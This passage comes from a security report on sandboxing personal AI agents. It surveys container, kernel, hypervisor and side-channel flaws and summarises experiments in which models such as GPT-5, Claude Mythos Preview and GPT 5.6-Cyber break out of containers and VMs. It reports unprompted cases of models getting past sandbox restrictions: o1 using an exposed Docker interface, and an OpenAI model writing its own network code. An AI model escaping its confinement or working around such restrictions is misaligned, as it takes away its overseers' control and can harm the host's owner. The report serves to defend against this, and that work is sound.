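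| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, July 2025 | A set-up program on the host trusted values from the image | A malicious image on a machine with the toolkit | Version 1.17.8 |
| runc, November 2025 (three flaws) | Race conditions and redirected writes to the kernel's control files | A container with custom mounts, usually from an untrusted image or build file | Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 |

A race condition is a flaw in which the result depends on the order of events, so an attacker can get past a check by changing something at the right moment. Sarai (2025) announced the November flaws in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* and called them "very easy-to-make logic flaws". Two of them affected every known version of runc. The similar programs crun and youki appeared to have the same kind of flaw. The flaws could allow a full escape or crash the host, but Sarai reported no attacks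 that used them.

One of the three runc flaws was a more sophisticated variant of a 2019 flaw that the maintainers had only partly fixed. They knew such an attack was possible and had discussed it at conferences as future work. They were still building a fuller defence when other researchers reported the new flaw.

The November flaws also show that several defences can fail together. Linux systems often add AppArmor or SELinux, which restrict what a program may do even when it runs as root. AppArmor's usual profile for Docker would have blocked one flaw, and SELinux's default policy should have blocked another, but the third let an attacker bypass both. Sarai recommended measures that reduce the container's privileges, such as running its programs as an ordinary user or mapping its root user to an unprivileged account on the host. An owner who had taken such measures before November was much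 better protected than one who relied on AppArmor.

The repair took more than 20 patches. The security update also introduced faults into Ubuntu's runc packages, and Ubuntu's *USN-7851-2* (2025) corrected them. If an update breaks a working agent, its owner may well delay the next update.

Even large companies can take a long time to install fixes. In 2021 researchers at Palo Alto Networks demonstrated an escape from a container in Microsoft's Azure Container Instances using the February 2019 flaw. The escape worked because the service was still running a version of runc from 2016. Microsoft repaired the service.

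Most of these flaws give little help to an attacker who has only hijacked an agent inside an existing container, because they require some control over how a container starts. An agent normally has that control only if it can build or launch containers itself. The February 2019 flaw is an exception, because it also worked when the host ran a command inside a running container. OpenClaw's sandbox runs each sandboxed command this way, so an old copy of runc would be a serious weakness there.

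The NVIDIA Container Toolkit lets a local model running in a container use the graphics card. The security firm Wiz found a flaw in it, disclosed in July 2025, that was rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. NVIDIA had needed two attempts to fix an earlier flaw in the toolkit, in September 2024 and February 2025. The danger was greatest for cloud services that run many customers' images on shared hardware. An owner who uses only images from known publishers is less exposed, although attackers can hijack a publisher's account.

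### Kernel flaws

An attacker usually doesn't need a special image to exploit a kernel flaw, because any program in a container can make system calls to the host's kernel. Dirty Pipe, which Linux developers fixed in 2022, let an ordinary program alter the kernel's in-memory copy of a file that the program was only allowed to read. The host and all its containers share these copies, and researchers showed that an attacker could use the flaw to escape a container. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists Dirty Pipe among the flaws that attackers have exploited, but CISA does not say there whether anyone used it to escape a container.

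Flaws of this kind keep appearing. In May 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim published a pair of flaws called Dirty Frag. The CyberSec Guru's *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)* places them in the same family.

Fixing a kernel flaw requires updating the host's kernel; updating the container does not fix it. On most home systems, the new kernel takes effect only after a restart, so an agent left running for months may still be on the flawed kernel long after the update has been downloaded. gVisor reduces the danger because an attack from inside it may never reach the faulty code in the host's kernel.

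### Why virtual devices are the weak points of a VM

To get from a VM to the host, an attacker has to find a flaw in something that accepts requests from inside the VM, such as a virtual device, which handles them constantly. For example, when the VM sends a network packet, its kernel puts the data and a description of it in memory that the host can also read. The device software on the host reads the description and processes the data. An attacker who controls the VM's kernel can give a false length or change the description after the software has checked it. If the software doesn't guard against this, it may write past the end of its own buffer, and the attacker may be able to run code on the host.

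Each virtual device adds emulation code that may contain flaws, and some of that code is old. In 2015 the security firm CrowdStrike disclosed VENOM, a flaw in the virtual floppy disk controller of QEMU, a widely used program that provides VMs with devices. The faulty code had been there since 2004, and on many systems an attacker could exploit it even if the VM had no floppy drive. A microVM avoids this kind of flaw by leaving such devices out.

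Convenience features such as a shared folder, a shared clipboard or a simple home network for the VM typically depend on helper programs on the host that accept requests from inside the VM. These programs are part of the boundary, so turning on folder sharing means trusting more software, though the owner may think of it as only a setting. An AI agent has also found flaws in QEMU, in a network helper called libslirp and in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux.

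### The VMware flaws that attackers used

Attackers have used VM escapes in practice. On 4 March 2025 Broadcom, which owns the virtualization company VMware, disclosed three flaws and said it had information that attackers had already exploited them. The most severe, which scored 9.3, was a race condition in an interface for communication between a VM and its host. The second let an attacker who controlled the host-side process for one VM write to the hypervisor's kernel. The third leaked memory from that process through a file-sharing feature.

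An attacker needed administrator rights inside the VM. Many owners give an agent these rights so that it can install software, and anyone who hijacks such an agent has them immediately. Broadcom offered no workaround, so updating was the only fix. All three flaws affected ESXi, VMware's server product. VMware Fusion, which runs on Macs, had only the memory leak.

In December 2025 the security firm Huntress investigated an intrusion in which the attackers brought a toolkit for escaping from VMs on ESXi. Huntress thought the toolkit probably used these three flaws, and file paths inside it suggested that its developers had begun work by February 2024, more than a year before Broadcom's announcement. During that time, a search of public records would not have found the flaws or any attacks using them.

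The attackers in that case targeted a company's server, where one escape can expose many VMs. A home computer running a single agent offers them much less, so escape attempts there are probably less common. Nobody publishes figures on how often such attempts happen, though, so they can't be ruled out.

### Januscape and ITScape

Januscape, or CVE-2026-53359, is a flaw in KVM that allows a VM to crash its host or take it over. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) describes it as a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. The flaw had been in Linux since 2010 and affected computers with Intel and AMD processors.

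The faulty code manages memory for nested virtualization, in which a VM runs its own VMs. KVM keeps tables that map the inner VM's memory addresses to the host's physical memory. KVM sometimes reused part of a table because the address matched, without checking that the entry served the same purpose. According to University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, a one-line change added the missing check.

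An attacker needed root inside a VM with nested virtualization available. An owner who puts a container inside a VM does not need nested virtualization and can turn it off. Someone who rents a VM and wants to run the agent in a microVM inside it will find the feature harder to avoid, and also has to wait for the rental company to patch the host's kernel.

Linux developers released kernels that fixed the Januscape flaw (CVE-2026-53359) on 4 July 2026, and the flaw became public two days later. Talos Linux, a system for running container clusters, still had no fixed version when Cozystack issued its advisory. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, described a public demonstration that crashed the host but did not take it over. Google evidently considered the flaw serious, since it paid $250,000 for it, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K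 for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known attacks at the time.

A month earlier, Kim had published ITScape, the first public escape from KVM on ARM processors. It exploits a race condition in the virtual interrupt controller, which passes signals from devices to the VM's processors. KVM runs the controller inside the host's kernel for speed, so an attacker who exploits the flaw gains control of the kernel directly. Most of QEMU's virtual devices run in a separate host process, and an attacker who exploits one of those still has to get out of that process.

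Nanos (2026), in *When the bug is real but the path isn't*, uses ITScape to argue for minimal runtimes, in which a VM contains little besides the one program it runs. The argument is persuasive for a single-purpose web service, but less so for a personal agent, which usually has a shell and permission to install software. A hijacker can use these to add whatever tools the minimal VM lacks.

### Firecracker and Apple's virtualization framework

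Few flaws in Firecracker itself have been published. In 2019 its developers fixed a buffer overflow, an error that lets data run past the space set aside for it. The flaw affected two versions and was in one of Firecracker's few virtual devices, the one a VM and its host use to exchange messages. It could crash the host-side program and possibly do more harm.

Firecracker's short record of published flaws is encouraging because Amazon uses it to run customers' code, which gives skilled people a strong reason to attack it. But Firecracker depends on KVM, and the catalogue lists KVM flaws, such as Januscape, under Linux, so an owner who looks up only Firecracker will miss them.

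Apple's virtualization framework is the usual way to run a VM on a recent Mac. It uses Apple's own hypervisor, so neither Januscape nor ITScape affected it. Apple does not publish the framework's source code, so outsiders can't inspect it as easily as Firecracker. Apple's security notes typically include one line on each flaw's possible effect and one on the fix. An owner can learn from them that an update is needed, but they provide little basis for comparing the framework with KVM.

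Mac owners who use Docker already have a VM, because Linux containers need a Linux kernel. Docker Desktop runs its containers inside one Linux VM, so an attacker who escapes from a container through a kernel flaw gains control of that VM, not macOS. But by default, Docker Desktop can share folders from the user's home directory with the VM, which weakens the separation considerably.

In August 2025, Docker fixed a flaw in Docker Desktop, CVE-2025-9074, that let any container reach Docker's control interface without a password, even if the owner had not shared the Docker socket. On Windows, a malicious container could gain access to the host's files with administrator rights. On Macs, the operating system's permission prompts limited the damage somewhat.

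### What official advice recommends

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, with formal guidance to follow. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the NCSC's scale for compute isolation, which ranges from running an agent beside other work with no isolation to giving it dedicated hardware. The NCSC warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in their own confinement, so it encourages organisations to use several layers of isolation and check the settings regularly. For particularly high-risk work, it considers a disconnected environment with tools downloaded in advance the most robust choice. The NCSC also advises keeping the agent's execution separate from the model service and other supporting systems where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger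 Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

The simplest way to follow the advice on layers is to put a container inside a VM, so that a hijacker has to escape from both. NVIDIA more explicitly recommends separating the agent's kernel from the host's with a microVM, a full VM or a Kata container, which is a container inside its own small VM. In 2014, the UK government's *Cloud security guidance separation*, since withdrawn, already described hypervisors as the typical way to separate customers who share a cloud provider's computers, with separate physical hardware as the alternative.

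Two layers of isolation protect much less if one mistake defeats both. If a hijacker has a 10% chance of escaping from the container and an independent 1% chance of escaping from the VM, the chance of reaching the host is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%. But if the owner shares a writable host folder with both the VM and the container inside it, the hijacker can change the files in that folder without escaping from either.

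Some governments don't accept a hypervisor for their most sensitive systems. GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, requires physical separation between systems of different classifications because "current virtualisation technology cannot guarantee separation". The Januscape flaw, which was in KVM for 16 years, supports that claim. The rule protects secrets that states try hard to steal, and few households need such a guarantee. Physical separation would make more sense for an owner whose laptop holds the keys to a large cryptocurrency account.

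### When an ordinary container is enough

In *Sandboxing and AI*, akingscote (2026) considers that ready-made sandboxes may be enough for lower-risk uses such as coding agents on a developer's own computer, but that tests of a model's hacking ability need a whole set of controls around the sandbox. The two cases differ in what the agent is likely to attempt and what it could reach if it escaped.

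The formula from the previous section roughly indicates when a container is enough. Suppose the agent runs on an old laptop that holds nothing of value, so the loss on the host is $500 instead of $20,000. With a 2% yearly chance of a hijack, reducing the chance of escape from 10% to 1% saves 0.02 × 0.09 × $500, or 90 cents a year, compared with $36 in the earlier example.

A container starts quickly, uses little memory and is easy to rebuild from a clean image. An owner is more likely to keep using one than an inconvenient VM, and OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, so for many owners the realistic alternative to a container is no boundary. But the container should run without root or privileged mode, without the Docker socket and with access only to the host folders the task requires. On a dedicated machine, an escape from the container exposes only that machine and whatever it can reach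 on the home network.

The case for containers is much weaker on the owner's everyday computer, which may hold saved logins and years of private files. A single kernel flaw can let someone who hijacks the agent take over the whole computer, so a VM is usually worth the extra trouble.

### What counts of published flaws cannot show

The number of published flaws in a product depends heavily on how hard people have looked for them, so comparing products by that number can mislead. Suppose product A has 20 flaws and researchers find half of them, while product B has 40 and researchers find 5%. The public record then shows 10 flaws for A and 2 for B, so someone choosing by the count would pick B, although it has twice as many in total.

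The number of published flaws depends heavily on how many people are looking for them. Suwansathit and colleagues trace OpenClaw's 470 advisories to three waves between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The first wave began with a coordinated audit that produced 73. Another 150 followed in the second half of February, before the developers had finished repairing the first group. The number rose because more people were examining the program, not because it had become several times more dangerous. Similarly, one researcher published Dirty Frag, ITScape and Januscape within about ten weeks, and the faulty code in Januscape was 16 years old.

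Flaws are also counted in different ways. The three runc flaws of November 2025 have separate CVE numbers, but their fixes overlap. OpenClaw identified people by names they could change, and this one mistake, repeated across messaging services, led to 13 advisories. A single hypervisor flaw can affect every product built on that hypervisor but still count once.

Severity scores for escape flaws depend on assumptions about how people use the software. Sarai scored the runc flaws at 7.3 for runc alone, but expected a much higher score for the same flaws in a networked system such as Docker. Arnold calculated 8.4 for Januscape and found other published scores of 7.8, 8.8 and 9.3. These scores differ partly because the scorers used different versions of the scale.

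Vulnerability catalogues cannot be used to calculate how often a boundary fails in use, because they do not record how many containers or VMs were running or how many of them an attacker escaped from. Public reports undercount escapes, since victims may not notice an escape or may not disclose it. An entry can also report no exploitation before many people have had time to look for attacks. CISA, for example, marked the OpenClaw sandbox flaw as not exploited about 16 hours after its CVE record appeared.

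## Experiments in which AI agents try to break out

To test whether an AI agent could find and use a flaw in its isolation by itself, researchers have put models in containers and virtual machines and told them to get out. In 2026 the models improved so fast that two of the main findings were out of date within months.

### How SandboxEscapeBench works

The most systematic test is SandboxEscapeBench, which Marchand and colleagues built at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In each of the benchmark's 18 tasks, the model works inside a container with a planted weakness and tries to read a short text, called the flag, from a file outside the container. Only the exact text counts as a success, so a model cannot pass by claiming to have escaped.

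Each container runs inside a VM to protect the testers' own computers, and the flag is in the VM's file system. A model that escapes from the container reaches only the VM.

All the planted weaknesses are publicly documented. Four tasks involve software that manages groups of containers, such as Kubernetes. Eight involve a container's settings or the program that starts it, and six involve the kernel. An owner of a personal agent could run into several of these weaknesses, including an exposed Docker socket, a privileged container, a writable host folder, the runc flaws of 2019 and 2024, and Dirty Pipe.

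A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need. The most obvious mistakes take less than ten minutes to exploit, and the hardest kernel exploits take one to two hours. Two other experts rated the tasks independently, and no two ratings of the same task differed by more than two points.

The model gets a shell, usually with root rights inside the container. It knows that it should escape but not which weakness the testers planted. It has a network connection but no search tool, and nobody monitors it or tries to stop it. In the original tests, each model made five attempts at every task, 90 in all, and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

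### Results for the first models

Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18%, and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, in 16%.

The paper gives two overall figures for Opus 4.5, 49% and 56%, without explaining the difference. Errors interrupted 13 of the model's 90 attempts. Leaving those out would raise 49% to about 57%, which is close to 56% but doesn't match it. The 49% is the better figure to use because it appears alongside the other models' results and has a stated margin of error, from 39% to 59%.

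Success rates fell sharply as the tasks got harder. The large models did very well at levels 1 and 2, where most tasks involve insecure settings. Judging by its totals, Opus 4.5 succeeded in nearly every attempt at those levels. At level 3, which includes the runc flaws and Dirty Pipe, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. No model solved any of the five tasks at levels 4 and 5.

Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so a model that fails with a small budget may succeed with a larger one. An attacker can also afford to try many times, because many attempts cost only about a dollar.

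Marchand and colleagues also told the models which weakness to look for. With a small budget, this helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a great deal. With a larger budget, it roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. Someone who hijacks an agent on a computer that its owner has not updated can get the same hint from a published description of a flaw.

During development, models found four ways to the flag that the designers had not intended. In two of them, the models logged in to the outer VM from inside the container, using default credentials that the maker of the VM software publishes. One route used the default password and the other used the default key, and neither involved a container flaw. These ambient credentials defeated a boundary designed by professional sandbox testers. The designers turned off password logins and replaced the key.

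### Claude Mythos Preview and the crashes

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, less than five months after it released Opus 4.5. The model solved all 18 tasks at least once in five attempts, including those at levels 4 and 5. Marchand and colleagues updated their paper because the public tasks could no longer distinguish between the best models. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, it also keeps a private set of tasks for its own tests.

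Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original limit, so some of its improvement over Opus 4.5 may come from the larger budget. The newer models also had more opportunity to learn about the planted flaws from public sources, although all of the flaws were already public before the first tests.

Mythos Preview solved every task at least once, but it failed in 14 of its 90 attempts, a success rate of about 84%. In all 14, it crashed its own sandbox and could no longer run commands. Some crashes stopped the outer VM, and others only the container or the software that runs it. An exploit for a kernel flaw often manipulates memory in ways the kernel was never designed for, and a small error can crash the whole system.

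The paper counts these crashes as failures, because in real use a crash would attract attention and end the agent's ability to act. That is reasonable for a monitored company server, but a container at home might crash at night and restart automatically, and the owner might never ask why. Counting crashes as failures also makes the newer models look less able than they are, since some of those attempts might have succeeded if the system had kept running. Crashes accounted for 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's 31 failures and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32.

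These percentages show that if an owner leaves one of these weaknesses in place, a capable model will probably find it. Because every task has a way out, they don't measure the chance that an agent will escape from a properly configured and updated container. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

### The Trail of Bits test

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes an August 2026 test of escape from a VM, which SandboxEscapeBench did not cover. An engineer at the security company had early access to GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model with strong hacking skills, and told it to break out of the VM and read a file on the host. Nobody had deliberately weakened the VM.

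The VM ran on QEMU and KVM on a Debian 12 host, an older release of a Linux distribution that favours stability over new software. After each escape or near escape, the engineer updated the host and let the agent try again. A separate attempt used Firecracker.

| Test | State of the host | Outcome | Flaws involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Debian 12 with an outdated kernel | The host froze after about an hour | Januscape, which was already public |
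| Round 2 | Debian 12 with its latest kernel | Escape | Two in libslirp, which its developers had fixed but Debian 12 had not |
| Round 3 | The newest QEMU and libslirp, with few features | Escape | Three unknown flaws, and one that Debian's kernel still had after Linux developers had fixed it |
| Firecracker | Not described | The host froze, but the agent did not escape | Kernel flaws that Linux developers had already fixed |

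Trail of Bits counts three escapes from the QEMU VM, but the test demonstrated only two. In the first round, the agent wrote its own exploit for Januscape, which froze the host without giving the agent access. The engineer had no doubt that the exploit would have worked after some revision, and that may well be right.

In the second round, the agent combined two flaws in libslirp, the helper program that gives a VM its network connection. Only one had a CVE number. The developers had fixed the other as an ordinary bug, so an owner who checked only the CVE catalogue would have missed it. The engineer had not known what libslirp was before the test.

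The third round took much longer, with the agent working for about 12 hours with little guidance. It first looked for services on the host that it could reach over the network and found a printing service with a known flaw, but AppArmor blocked access to the files it needed. It then tried to read the host's memory through flaws in the processor, but this method was too unreliable. Finally, it studied the source code of the kernel, QEMU and related programs, and built an exploit from one flaw in QEMU, one in libslirp and two in KVM.

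It also found three unpatched flaws in QEMU and libslirp that it did not use. One needed a virtual display, which this VM did not have, so leaving out a feature closed off a possible escape route. This is consistent with the argument for microVMs.

### How much the test conditions matter

The test used one computer, and the engineer did not repeat the rounds, so there is no success rate. Another host might have lasted longer or failed sooner.

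The engineer had also turned off the host's processor mitigations, which protect against attacks such as Meltdown and Spectre but slow the host down somewhat. This made the host less secure than a normal one, but the agent failed when it tried to exploit the missing protection, and both successful exploits used software flaws.

A more serious limitation is that the agent ran on the host and logged in to the VM from there. The engineer did this because a failed exploit could crash the VM. The agent might cheat, but the engineer accepted that because anyone could check the final exploit afterwards. However, an agent on the host keeps its notes when the VM crashes, and it can look up the exact kernel version and settings, which an agent inside the VM has to work out.

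The engineer restarted the computer by hand each time it froze, so the agent could learn from its failures. A hijacked agent at home would also need someone to restart the computer. An owner who has to do that several times a day may wonder what is wrong, or just blame the computer.

Finally, the agent had explicit orders to escape, and GPT 5.6-Cyber is unusually good at this kind of work. A household assistant may run on a weaker model or one that refuses such requests. The test is therefore a poor guide to how often a personal agent would escape. But the flaws are real, and several were in the newest versions of widely used software.

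### Whether updates would have been enough

One response is that the engineer should have kept the host up to date. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) presents the result as proof that VMs and operating systems need better maintenance. There is good evidence for this, since fixes existed for every flaw in the first two rounds. In the third, a newer kernel would have stopped the exploit as the agent built it, because one of the four flaws it used was already fixed there. Trail of Bits agrees that a Linux version with rapid updates is now a requirement.

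Software with every update available on the day of the test would still have been vulnerable, however, because the third exploit used three flaws that the developers didn't know about. The agent also had other flaws in reserve, so fixing one might only have delayed it.

The security of virtual machines may improve, because the maintainers of QEMU and KVM can use the same models to search their own code, and each repair removes a flaw for everyone who updates. This could take years, though, because the programs are large and developers keep adding to them. The maintainers also have to find every flaw that allows an escape, since an attacker needs only one.

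*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quoted the Trail of Bits findings and commented that using a VM this way "won't work". That claim was too broad for the evidence at the time, because the tests had shown that one common kind of VM could fail against a very capable agent, but Firecracker had held.

Trail of Bits recommended Firecracker or something similar, fewer privileges and features, active monitoring, a limit on how long agents can run, and a fresh environment for each use. The last two are hard to apply to a persistent personal agent, which has to run all the time and keep its memory files.

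### Tests on hardened microVMs

On 18 August 2026 the cloud company Vercel (2026) began a harder test of Firecracker, offering up to $1 million in total to researchers who could break out of its sandbox within two weeks. Each Vercel sandbox is a Firecracker microVM with a container inside. A firewall on the host checks outgoing connections and can add credentials to requests, so the code in the microVM never holds them. Vercel's engineers assume that this code is hostile and fully controls the microVM's kernel.

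Shortly before the contest, Vercel's chief technology officer had a freely downloadable model without safeguards try to break out of the sandbox. The model did not escape, but it mapped the microVM's kernel, built its own VM to test ideas, and wrote a program to search for flaws automatically.

Researchers at the security company pwn.ai did better. Yibelo reports in *PwnEscape* that they found a serious flaw within three days and developed it into a full escape on their own KVM system. The flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, which handles traffic from the VM, not in KVM or Firecracker. Linux developers have since fixed it.

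GPT-5.6 Sol played a large part in this research by analysing source code, exploring possible attacks and challenging the researchers' assumptions, but people chose the questions and directed the work. The result therefore shows what skilled people can do with a capable model, and is weaker evidence of what an agent could do by itself from inside a microVM.

Vercel's chief executive confirmed the finding on 3 October and called it a flaw in KVM, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026). Few details were public then. In the Russian news report *Из гостевой VM прямо в root*, Antipov (2026) contrasted the finding with Firecracker's success in August and warned against concluding that every KVM or Firecracker system was vulnerable.

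Yibelo's *Firecracker VM Escape* describes how the same researchers used the flaw in November to escape a Firecracker microVM and run code as root on the host. OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026) reported the demonstration on 8 November. Firecracker's performance in the Trail of Bits test is therefore no longer a reason to think that an agent cannot escape from Firecracker.

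The contest still suggests that a hardened microVM is much harder to escape than an ordinary VM. Vercel rated only one report as critical, although it offered skilled researchers up to $50,000 for each one. As with Januscape, the fix is an update to the host's kernel, not to Firecracker.

These later tests do not count as replications of the August one because they used other hosts and models, and people had a much larger role. Using a Mac does not guarantee protection either. In July, researchers got the Claude Cowork agent out of its Linux VM on a Mac, according to SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark. An owner choosing between gVisor and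 a microVM, for example, has to compare results from tests with different attackers, budgets and rules.

### Ability and inclination

In all of these experiments, the model was told to escape, or people directed it towards that goal. They therefore measure whether a model can get out when it tries, not whether it would try without being told to. A model's ability to escape and its inclination to try can vary independently.

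Benchmark scores can reflect both an agent's ability to escape and its willingness to try. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of its SandboxEscapeBench attempts, far below the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have made it a worse agent, but reluctance may also explain part of its low score. It refused four of the 18 tasks in its first response and gave up early in 92% of its failed attempts. In many transcripts it asked for proof of authorisation before going on. The Claude models in the first tests almost never refused, and they usually kept trying until they ran out of tokens.

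The instructions encouraged the model to cooperate by telling it that it was helping an ethical security company and had permission to do anything necessary. An attacker can falsely claim the same, so a model that escapes only with permission offers limited protection.

Cases in which nobody asked for an escape provide evidence of whether AI agents are inclined to attempt one. Marchand and colleagues recount a 2024 security exercise in which OpenAI's o1 model was asked to find a flag. It found a badly configured Docker control interface on the testers' host and used it to start containers and read protected files, a route the exercise had not asked it to take. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model tried to get past its sandbox's network limits after its permitted connection failed. OpenAI's agents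 also got around network restrictions during the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In each case the model had a task and worked around an obstacle. These individual incidents don't show how often such behaviour occurs. Rashidi cites one measurement of a milder problem, in which agents given realistic prompts took harmless actions outside their instructions in up to 17.1% of cases. That figure can't be used to estimate how often agents try to escape, because going beyond a request is very different from attacking a hypervisor.

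The distinction affects which threats to a persistent personal agent the experiments cover. If an attacker hijacks the agent and orders it to escape, its ability to do so matters most. Otherwise, the agent would need its own reason to leave the VM, and tasks such as sorting mail or booking a train rarely provide one. The agent is much more likely to encounter a blocked website or an expired login, and it can look for another network connection or a credential already available in its environment without attacking the hypervisor. Vercel similarly says that one overlooked network path would be enough to get around its own sandbox.

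The earlier formula can show how the expected loss rises as models get better at escaping. The chance q that a hijacker escapes to the host is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If half of hijackers try and 2% of attempts succeed, q is 0.01, and the expected yearly loss with the earlier figures is $204. If better models raise the success rate to 80%, q rises to 0.4 and the loss to 0.02 × ($10,000 + 0.4 × $20,000), or $360. Both totals include the same $200 from granted credentials. The loss without any boundary is $600, so the VM's expected yearly saving falls from $396 to $240, or by about 40%.

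These success rates are only illustrations, but they show why the case for a dedicated machine on a guest network gets stronger as models improve. An agent that escapes in that setup finds little of value and has few other devices to attack.

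## Laboratory work on side channels

An agent that can't escape from a VM may still be able to read data outside it, because the VM and its host run on the same processor. Researchers have extracted encryption keys across a VM boundary this way without taking control of the host. Others have analyzed encrypted network traffic to infer what people asked a chatbot. Moving the agent to a separate computer doesn't hide that traffic.

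### How programs on one processor leak data

A processor keeps recently used data in caches, small memories that are much faster than main memory. Programs that share a cache affect each other's speed, so one program can time its own memory reads to work out which parts of the cache another has just used. Which parts a program uses sometimes depends on a secret, such as an encryption key.

Branch predictors make the problem worse. A program often has to choose between two paths before the data that decides the choice has arrived, so the processor predicts the path from past behaviour and starts work on it. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but data it loaded along the way can remain in the cache. In a Spectre attack, the attacker influences these predictions to make the processor briefly load data the attacker has no right to read, then recovers that data through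 cache timing.

A hypervisor gives each VM its own kernel and its own share of memory, but VMs and the host's software take turns on the same processor cores and share those cores' caches and branch predictors. With hyperthreading, two programs run on one core at the same time and share its fastest cache. The hypervisor can clear these shared parts every time it switches between VMs, but this slows the machine, so developers tend to block only the attacks they know about.

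### VMScape

In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack in which a malicious VM reads the memory of QEMU, the host program that provides its virtual devices. They demonstrated it on a KVM host with an AMD Zen 4 processor and an unmodified copy of QEMU. The attack read 32 bytes per second and exposed disk encryption keys, according to the abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection (Spectre-BTI) Attack Primitives on CPUs* (2025). Extracting a key took about 18 minutes, according to OODA Loop's *VMScape*. At 32 bytes per second, a 256-bit key takes one second to read, so most of that time presumably went into finding it.

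SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reported that the attack worked on all AMD Zen processors and on older Intel ones. The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* lists more affected processors, including many Intel ones from the Alder Lake generation onwards, so even a fairly new laptop may be vulnerable.

The repair, which comes with an ordinary kernel update, clears the branch predictor at certain switches between the VM and QEMU. According to Semiconductor Engineering, the ETH Zurich researchers found that this has very little effect on speed in common situations. Few owners of a personal agent would therefore notice it.

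VMScape reads QEMU's memory, which usually holds less valuable data than the memory of the owner's browser. However, the Linux kernel documentation warns that a program inside a VM may be able to use the hypervisor as a confused deputy to attack the VM's own kernel. This matters if the owner runs the agent under an ordinary user account and keeps other credentials under a different account in the same VM.

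### L1TF Reloaded

In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues attacked one VM from another on a commercial cloud. Their attack, L1TF Reloaded, combines two weaknesses that developers had considered harmless on their own. The first is L1TF, a 2018 flaw in older Intel processors that lets a VM read data in a core's fastest cache. Cloud companies had dealt with it by keeping other customers' data out of that cache. The second is a common code pattern in KVM that an attacker can use to bring such data back into the cache.

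The researchers rented VMs from Google Cloud and AWS through ordinary accounts, with both companies' permission. The VMs ran on physical machines reserved for the researchers, so no other customer's data was at risk. One VM was the attacker and another was the victim, a web server whose private key would let a thief impersonate the website.

On Google Cloud, the attack recovered the complete key in 25 of 28 runs and took 14.2 hours on average. It read about one byte per second, and roughly half the bytes were wrong on the first reading because of a defence that Google has not made public. The first step, finding where data lies in memory, took more than three quarters of the time. Reading the key took less than half an hour. When the researchers added VMs that kept the memory, disk and network busy, all ten runs succeeded, in about 15 hours each.

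On AWS the attack could detect the victim VMs but could not read their data, because Amazon's hypervisor keeps customers' memory out of its own address space. Linux developers have since removed the code pattern, and Amazon and Google have both installed the change. Google also added a defence similar in purpose to Amazon's and paid a reward of more than $150,000.

More thorough fixes cause larger slowdowns. Stopping L1TF completely in software would require turning off a processor feature that VMs need to run fast, and cloud companies consider the resulting slowdown too great. *Quarantine*, an earlier research design, runs the hypervisor and the VMs on different cores. It stops 24 of 27 known attacks of this type on Intel processors, with an average slowdown of 11.2% on one set of benchmarks.

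A personal agent in a rented VM is in the same position as the web server because its tokens are in memory. A neighbouring customer could in principle steal them without hijacking the agent. SC Media's *Public clouds threatened by old vulnerabilities* reports that the researchers thought such flaws were probably little threat to regular users but a serious one to companies that rent out shared hardware.

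### Attacks published in 2026

LoongLeak, an attack that German researchers published in August 2026, also crosses a VM boundary. It affects processors from the Chinese company Loongson and can expose data such as disk encryption keys and password hashes, including data on the host. SC Media's *Loongson processors vulnerable to LoongLeak cache attack* (2026) reports that no software fix is feasible, so owners have to replace the processor or turn off hyperthreading. Few people outside China use these processors.

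Another attack that month stole an access token, the kind of credential a personal agent holds, from a program on Cloudflare Workers. This service runs many customers' small programs on shared machines. The programs are not in separate VMs, so the attack did not test VM boundaries. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026) also reports that Cloudflare has blocked the attack. At 12 bits per second, a 300-character token with eight bits per character would take 200 seconds to read.

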